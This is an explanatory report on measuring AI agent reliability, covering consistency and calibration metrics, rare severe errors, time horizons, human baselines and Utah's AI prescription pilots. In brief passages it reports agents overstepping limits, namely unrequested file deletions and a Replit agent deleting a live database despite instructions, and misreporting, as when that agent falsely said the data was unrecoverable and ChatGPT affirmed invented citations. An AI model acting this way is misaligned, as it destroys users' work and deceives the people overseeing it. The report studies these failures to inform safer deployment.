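| A | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| B | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| C | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| D | 0 of 5 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

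Its outcome consistency is the average of the last column, 0.60. Task D raises the score even though the agent never passes it, because the formula scores predictable failure as highly as predictable success. For GPT-5.5 on PhysicianBench, the figures in the earlier table give a score of about 0.70, more than half of which comes from the 38 tasks it always failed. A consistency score is therefore useful only alongside a success rate.

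Robustness is a ratio of two success rates, capped at 1:

robustness = success rate under changed conditions / normal success rate

If an agent passes 60% of its tasks normally and 48% after someone rewords the instructions, its robustness to rewording is 0.8.

Calibration compares the agent's confidence with its results. The researchers sort the attempts into groups by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share that passed, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on six tasks and passes three of them, then reports 60% confidence on four tasks and passes two. The gaps are 40 and 10 points, so:

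calibration = 1 − (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.72

Confidence figures can be well calibrated without being useful. An agent that reports 50% confidence on every task and passes half of them is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. An accounting firm that wants to review only the doubtful entries needs discrimination more than calibration.

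### Two years of models

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, whose 165 tasks involve web research and files, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after they removed those with faulty answers. Each agent ran every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers also gave each agent five rewordings of each task, made its tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats of its data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

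Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, much less than accuracy did. The gains were moderate on the airline tasks and almost zero on GAIA. Agents often solved a task on some runs but failed it on others. They usually chose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

The average hides some progress. Calibration improved noticeably in the newer models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. So on GAIA, a recent model's average confidence may roughly match how often it is right without indicating which of its answers are wrong.

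Most agents handled tool failures and changed data formats well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. For example, an agent may handle "cancel my subscription" correctly but not "end my plan." Agents may have handled tool failures well partly because the faults were mild. In OccuBench, faulty tool replies that looked normal cut the average success rate by about a fifth (a robustness of 0.79).

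On the airline tasks, the newest models broke far fewer rules than the older ones. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for all the models. High-severity violations were rare but still occurred.

The slow improvement in consistency is hard to interpret because an agent can become less consistent as it gets better. An agent that fails every run has a consistency of 1. If a new version passes 30% of its runs on each task, its consistency drops to 0.16. This may help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another reason, that larger models can approach a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

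Neither benchmark covers medical or legal tasks, and the study tested each agent with only one scaffold per benchmark. It also predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The study is good evidence that accuracy and reliability can improve at different speeds, but weak evidence of how reliably a current agent would handle patient records or contracts.

### Whether reliability needs its own measurement

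Critics could argue that developers should simply make agents more capable, because reliability follows from capability. An agent that passes every task is consistent, and it would be perfectly calibrated if it always said it was certain.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy, and current agents are far from it. Two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Users can learn which tasks to keep away from an agent that always fails the same ones, but they can't do this with an agent that fails different tasks each time.

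By the consistency formula, an agent that passes 98% of its runs must have a true consistency of at least 0.92, which is (2 × 0.98 − 1)². An agent that passes 75% could have a consistency anywhere from 0.25 to 1. So accuracy is enough to judge consistency near the top of the scale, but not at the scores most professional benchmarks report. Even near the top, it doesn't show how serious the remaining failures are.

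The other objection is that people don't always want consistency. Someone who asks for marketing ideas wants different ones each time, and an agent that always follows the same steps may be worse at getting around an obstacle. The researchers accept this and say users can leave out or reweight the measures that don't suit their work. A law firm might welcome variety when it asks for possible arguments but not when it asks for a filing deadline. This is sensible, but it means a single overall reliability score can't serve every user, so buyers should look at the separate measures.

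Whether a success rate is acceptable also depends on who checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable without supervision. A reviewer can catch a bad draft before it goes out, but an unsupervised agent can pay a refund to the wrong customer before anyone notices the mistake.

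An agent's stated doubts help only if someone acts on them. The agents that Peng and colleagues tested in DMAIC-Bench often continued after reporting a failed check, so a company would do better to have its own software stop the agent at that point than to rely on the agent's warning.

### Rare errors that do serious harm

A success rate doesn't measure the harm an agent does, and an attempt can pass even if the agent deleted a file along the way. In APEX-Agents, 36 of 30,720 runs involved unrequested deletions. GPT-5.2 accounted for 21 of these runs, Grok 4 for six, Gemini 3 Flash for five, and Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B for two each.

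The overall rate is low, but GPT-5.2 deleted files in 21 of its 3,840 runs, or about one in 183. A firm that gave it 1,000 similar tasks a week could expect it to delete files in five or six of them. Losing a spare copy would hardly matter, but losing the only version of a valuation model could delay a deal.

Averages handle this kind of difference badly. Rabanser and colleagues weight violations by severity, with 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, and calculate:

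safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks and one that commits a catastrophic violation in 1% of tasks both score 0.99, though a hospital would not consider them equally safe. The researchers recognise that averaging can hide rare disasters and leave safety out of their overall reliability score, but a buyer also needs to know the number of violations at each level of severity.

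Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking deleted nothing in 3,840 runs each. That doesn't mean they never would. If an agent makes a certain error in a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The largest error rate that is still plausible is the one that would give a clean record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

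p ≈ 3/n

After n runs without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Runs without a severe error | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 |
| 300 | 1%, or 1 in 100 |
| 3,840 | 0.08%, or 1 in 1,280 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A tester needs about 30,000 runs without a severe error to rule out a severe error rate of one in 10,000. That is almost as many as Vidgen and colleagues ran for all eight agents combined. If one severe error occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 runs. At roughly $4.70 per run, the cost of Claude Opus 5.5 on HealthAgentBench, 30,000 runs would cost about $140,000, not including the cost of checking the results.

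The rule also assumes independent runs, but eight attempts at the same task are not fully independent. If only some kinds of task lead an agent to delete files, the number of different tasks matters more than the number of runs. With 480 tasks, the bound for the three models with no deletions would be about 0.6%. If the risk depends on the project instead, the bound would be about 9%, because there are only 33 projects. Both bounds apply only to work that resembles the test.

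Testing alone can't establish very low error rates. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and nobody could fly three billion test hours to prove it. Engineers instead work out how a system could fail and limit the consequences. Even without knowing an agent's true error rate, a company can limit the harm from its mistakes by removing its permission to delete files, keeping backups and requiring a person to approve large payments.

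### Time horizons at 50% success

Many people know AI progress mainly through time horizons, published by the evaluator METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a newer and harder set of tasks.

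An agent with a 27-hour horizon fails half of its attempts at tasks of that length. The tasks are mostly software work, so the figure doesn't show that an agent can do more than three days of a lawyer's work. A clinic that handles 200 refill requests a day would get about 100 wrong at a 50% success rate and two wrong at 99%.

At the task length that marks a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success on an individual task can be far from 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. APEX-Agents and PhysicianBench showed the same pattern.

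METR estimates horizons by fitting a curve to the success rates on tasks of different lengths. If t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b controls how steeply success falls, the curve has the form:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of two hours. Then b is about 0.86, and the curve predicts 99% success only on tasks of about three minutes or less. This figure is an extrapolation and could be far off, because a two-parameter curve can't fit the middle and the top separately. But it shows how quickly the usable task length can shrink as the required success rate rises. An Epoch AI essay argues that this effect can shrink a one-hour horizon more than ten-fold.

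METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. In a post on the method's limits, METR (2026) says that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, especially when errors are costly and hard to spot. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths, consistent with the rule of three (3/300 is 1%). In January, the whole suite had 228 tasks, and only 31 were eight hours or longer (METR, 2026).

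The answer keys would also have to be almost perfect. If 2% of the tasks are faulty, an agent that never makes a mistake scores 98%, and its measured 99% horizon is zero. The original APEX-Agents couldn't show that any agent was 99% reliable, because its judge probably marked about 7% of correct answers wrong on a typical task.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, since the trends at 50% and 80% success look alike. If so, agents are getting better at work that demands high reliability too, but starting from much shorter horizons. Horizons also vary by kind of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, so a horizon measured on programming can't be assumed to apply to a hospital's record system.

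Data from real work support this. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons based on benchmarks with the figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and similar data from Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam converted scores from another index into time horizons instead of using METR's measurements. Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible. Still, these problems would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

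A fixed threshold like 99% can be too strict, since people fail too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The idea is reasonable, but METR says its testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, so their failure rate is a poor measure of human reliability. A company can avoid this problem by comparing the agent's error rate with its own staff's on the same work.

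### Checking reliability

Anyone who plans to use an agent repeatedly needs pass^k and the number of runs behind it. Together with pass@k for the same k, it shows what share of tasks the agent always, sometimes and never passed. If pass^8 is close to pass@1, the agent's successes are mostly repeatable, but if it is much lower, many of them depended on luck and someone has to check every result.

Published calibration figures should come with a measure of discrimination, which is how well the agent's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, or at least with the success rate among the answers the agent was most sure of. If the agent was right on 95% of those and 40% of the rest, staff can concentrate on checking the rest. If the two rates are similar, staff can't use the agent's confidence to reduce their checking.

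Developers should report severe errors separately, counting those in passing runs as well as failing ones, and state the number of runs and different tasks. If no severe errors occurred, the highest plausible rate is 3 divided by the number of runs. A buyer can't tell from an average safety score alone whether the agent made many small mistakes or a few disastrous ones.

A company can measure all of this in a small trial by running 20 routine tasks five times each, plus an extra run with the request reworded. In every run, it should also ask the agent how confident it is. The company should decide beforehand which errors count as severe, such as a payment to the wrong account or a missed drug interaction. Even if a hundred runs produce no severe errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, or higher if the tasks are similar, so a person should keep approving any action that the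 company can't undo.

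## What human comparisons and real use show

A success rate is easier to judge next to the results of people doing the same work. Few professional benchmarks include this human baseline, and fewer still check whether an agent performs as well in a real clinic or office.

### Accountants and Claude on the same accounts

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), which Mercor published in October 2026, compares 12 accountants with Claude Opus 5 on simplified versions of four APEX-Accounting tasks. Each task required searching a company's month-end files for the right numbers, doing the calculations and delivering a table of results. Without AI, the accountants averaged about 37%, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and took less than ten minutes each time.

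Mercor calls the participants junior accountants, but all were licensed and they averaged about five and a half years' experience, so lack of training is unlikely to explain the gap. Models have also improved quickly on these tasks. GPT-4o scored close to zero, and OpenAI's o3 overtook the average accountant in spring 2025.

The study supports the claim that a leading model can beat qualified people on well-defined, medium-length accounting tasks when the files contain everything it needs. It doesn't show that accountants get most of their monthly accounts wrong. The tasks were originally written to defeat AI models, so they contain hidden requirements that build on one another, and overlooking a single number could lose most of the marks. The task writers expected a junior accountant to score only about 30%. The participants also had no colleagues to ask and didn't know the company, whereas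 an accountant at work usually knows the client from previous months.

The perfect score is also uncertain because it comes from only four tasks. An agent that could do half of all tasks like these would have about a 6% chance (0.5^4) of being able to do all four in a random sample. Simplifying the tasks probably raised the score a lot too, since no model was nearly this consistent on the full versions in July.

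Barton puts the cost at $0.21 per criterion Opus 5 met and $10.35 per criterion the accountants met, a ratio of 49 to 1. The ratio is this high partly because the accountants scored low, so their wages are divided by fewer criteria. If they had met every criterion in the same time, their cost would have been about $3.80 per criterion, or 18 times the model's. Neither ratio includes the time someone would spend checking the model's table before the company relied on it.

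Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the model got a perfect score, which a person could not improve. The study therefore has no results for accountants working with AI, the arrangement most firms would start with.

### Patients with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, is a large randomised study of people working with AI, though it tested older chatbots, not agents. Each of the 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, read a description of a medical problem, such as a sudden severe headache, and played the patient. They had to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions they had considered.

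The Oxford-led team randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant |
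|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants with a chatbot listed a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time, but participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

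As the table shows, the first part of the loss occurred because participants often left out symptoms, so the model had less information than in the solo test. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the participant added more in just seven of those. The rest of the loss occurred when participants had to choose the right suggestion. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of which were correct, and the participants' choices were hardly more accurate.

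The models' answers could also depend on small differences in wording. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether ordinary tests would have predicted these results. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were mostly higher than their scores with human participants, and largely unrelated to them. The models also scored higher with simulated patients than with the participants, and the two sets of scores were only weakly related. This is a reason for caution about PatientAgentBench, which also relies on simulated patients.

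Newer agents may do better, especially if their instructions tell them to ask about symptoms before giving advice. As in the human studies of τ-bench, the participants followed a script, so real patients might do better or worse.

### Professionals who check the work

Giving the tool to a doctor may not solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model barely improved doctors' diagnoses. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

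A 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, had a better result. It covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Some clinicians had an assistant based on GPT-4o that read their notes during the visit and warned them about possible mistakes, but they still made every decision. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The two groups' patients didn't differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better. The model is now old and OpenAI sells it, but the evidence comes from real visits.

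The best-known legal example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 after their brief cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real and believed its answer. Courts have since penalised many other lawyers for similar mistakes. These rulings show that invented citations can reach a court when nobody opens the cited cases, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody counts the AI-assisted briefs that were fine.

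*AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), a controlled experiment, gives a better idea of what lawyers gain from AI. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues had 127 law students complete six legal tasks, some without AI and some with one of two tools. OpenAI's o1-preview, a general model, raised productivity by 34% to 140% on most of the tasks, but it also introduced some invented material into the students' work. Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before answering, raised productivity by 38% to 115%, and its users' work contained about as much invented material as work done without AI. However, the participants were students rather than practising lawyers, and both tools are several generations old.

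For finance, Choi and Xie studied real bookkeeping in *Human + AI in Accounting*, also from 2025. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed records from 79 small and medium-sized firms. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week, and AI use was associated with finishing monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner. The firms and accountants chose whether to use AI, so better-organised ones may have adopted it first, which could explain some of the differences.

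The strongest field evidence in operations comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 support workers as a company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies, which workers could use, edit or ignore. They report that workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The least experienced workers gained the most, while the quality of the best workers' replies fell slightly. The assistant used an early GPT model that would score very poorly on today's agent benchmarks.

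An agent that acts without this kind of check can do damage quickly. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of a customer, the investor Jason Lemkin, even though he had told it to make no changes. It also told him, wrongly, that the data couldn't be restored. As with the court cases, we can't tell from one incident how often this happens.

### When a mediocre agent saves time

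These cases help explain why a benchmark score can overstate or understate how well a system works in practice. The Oxford chatbots scored well when tested alone, but in use they depended on people who didn't know which symptoms to mention or which suggestion to believe. The support assistant was weak, but its users could quickly recognize a bad reply.

A rough calculation shows how much the cost of checking matters. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, checking the agent's attempt takes c hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the person redoes every failed attempt from scratch, the average time with the agent is:

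c + (1 − p) × T

The agent saves time if its success rate, p, is greater than c/T, where c is the time needed to check its work and T is the time needed to do the task without it. For a legal memo that takes four hours to write and one hour to check, the agent has to succeed more than 25% of the time. A 40% success rate reduces the average time per memo from 4 hours to 3.4, while a 20% rate raises it to 4.2. If checking took three hours because the lawyer had to repeat most of the research, the agent would need a success rate above 75%.

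The formula assumes that a failed attempt is worthless and that the checker finds every failure. A partly correct memo often saves some time, which lowers the success rate the agent needs. Missed errors matter more. With a 40% success rate and a lawyer who catches nine failures out of ten, 6% of the memos would still go out wrong (0.6 × 0.1). Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the firm's memos were wrong before it used the agent.

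### Utah's prescription pilots

Benchmarks do not measure how often an agent errs on an organisation's own cases, or how many of those errors a reviewer catches. A staged release can measure both. At first, people must approve each action before the agent takes it. In the next stage they review its decisions afterwards, and in the last they check only a sample. The agent moves to each new stage only if its results are good enough.

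A Utah state agency can suspend certain rules for an AI product for a limited time. Its first medical pilot began in January 2026 with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The company's co-founder said at launch that the AI had matched physicians' plans in 99.2% of 500 cases, according to techdatorom's *Utah becomes first state to pilot AI for prescription renewals*.

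Live results were lower. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. According to TechTarget, the other 28% of cases went to a physician. Out of every 100 requests, then, physicians disagreed with about six of the AI's recommended renewals. Yesil's *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (2026) reports that agreement rose to 97% after a second review, which would leave about two disputed renewals per 100 requests.

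The 99.2% and the 91% may come from different kinds of cases, so the difference doesn't precisely measure what the company's own test missed. The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. Agreement between an AI and a physician doesn't prove that either is right. Yesil points out that agreement measures whether the AI follows the protocol, not whether patients avoid harm.

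The disputed renewals did little harm because a clinician still had to authorise every request. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic rated the disagreements as minor to moderate risk at most. The agency also said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

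*Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only when it launched and called in April for it to stop, but the state refused. An analysis in JAMA Health Forum found the pilot's safeguards meaningful but the pre-launch evidence limited, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

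Doctronic could originally leave the first stage after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state now requires 250 for each group of medications. Under the old rule, the AI could have left that stage after mostly routine blood pressure renewals, then renewed drugs that physicians had hardly seen it handle.

A second company, Legion Health, has stricter targets for renewing psychiatric medication. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and then more than 99% on the next 1,000, which allows nine. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a 13% chance of passing the first test but almost no chance of passing the second. However, physicians review those 1,000 cases only after the prescriptions have gone to the pharmacy, so patients would be at risk until the larger test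 revealed the problem.

### What 100 or 500 acne patients can establish

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI from Nolla Health start new treatments (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review). The AI can prescribe only creams and gels, and only to adults whose acne isn't severe. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

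The state's own description is stricter in some ways and looser in others. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. To leave that stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that should block the AI from prescribing. The last stage requires a monthly sample of at least 10% of cases.

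By the rule of three, a clean record at each of Nolla's milestones would establish the following, with 95% confidence:

| Patients without an error | Highest plausible error rate | Errors that rate would cause in 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |

Five hundred cases without harm would be decent evidence of safety if the worst risk were skin irritation, but not if a mistake could kill. If the AI seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no such case among the first 500 (0.999^500).

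The table is also a best case, because the state allows some disagreement. If physicians disagreed with exactly 5% of decisions, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 10% after 100 patients and 7% after 500.

The evidence on hard stops could be weaker still, because only patients who should be blocked can test them. If 20 of the 500 patients were pregnant or had another such condition, and the AI blocked all 20, its true miss rate for such patients could still be as high as 14%. The company could learn more by adding invented patients who should be blocked.

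Sampling finds common errors but often misses rare ones. Suppose the service treats 1,000 patients a month and makes five serious errors. A random 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time (0.9^5). If a patient is severely harmed, the state also requires the company to report it within 24 hours and go back to having physicians review every prescription. But this works only if somebody notices the harm. A reviewer who relies on the same photograph and patient answers as the AI may make the same mistake, and a patient whose rash wasn't acne may just go to another doctor. Calling patients a few weeks later would catch more of these cases than a second look at the photograph.

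### Checking an agent beside the staff

A company can run its own version of the first stage before an agent does any live work. The easiest way to start is with past cases, such as last year's refund disputes or the last six month-end closes. The files must exclude anything dated after the employee began the work, because a later email may contain the answer. The old decision may also be wrong, so someone should review each case where the agent disagrees with it before counting the disagreement as an error.

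The agent can then work on current cases in parallel with the staff, without sending or changing anything. Employees should finish their own version before they see the agent's, since people tend to accept a plausible answer they have already seen. A reviewer who doesn't know which version came from the agent can grade both. This gives the company its own human baseline, set by people who have the colleagues and knowledge of the client that Mercor's accountants lacked. Staff should also record how long it takes to check the agent's work, because an accurate agent may still not save time.

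The company has to decide in advance what result would end the trial. Otherwise it can easily explain away each failure, or stop as soon as the results look good. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of cases, and a manager reviews its work in batches of ten and approves the agent after the first perfect batch. The agent has about a two in three chance of being approved within ten batches.

A firm willing to correct 10% of an agent's work could use a simple stopping rule, such as ending the trial if ten or more of the first 50 cases need correcting. An agent with a true error rate of 10% would fail this test only about 2% of the time, while one with an error rate of 30% would fail it 96% of the time. An agent with an error rate of 20% would pass almost half the time, so a firm that needs to reject such an agent reliably has to test more cases. A single error that the firm has classed as severe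 should end the trial.

The same rule should apply after the agent goes live, and one person should have the authority to apply it. The agent should return to full review when it gets a new model, a new tool or a new kind of case, because the earlier results came from a different system or different work.
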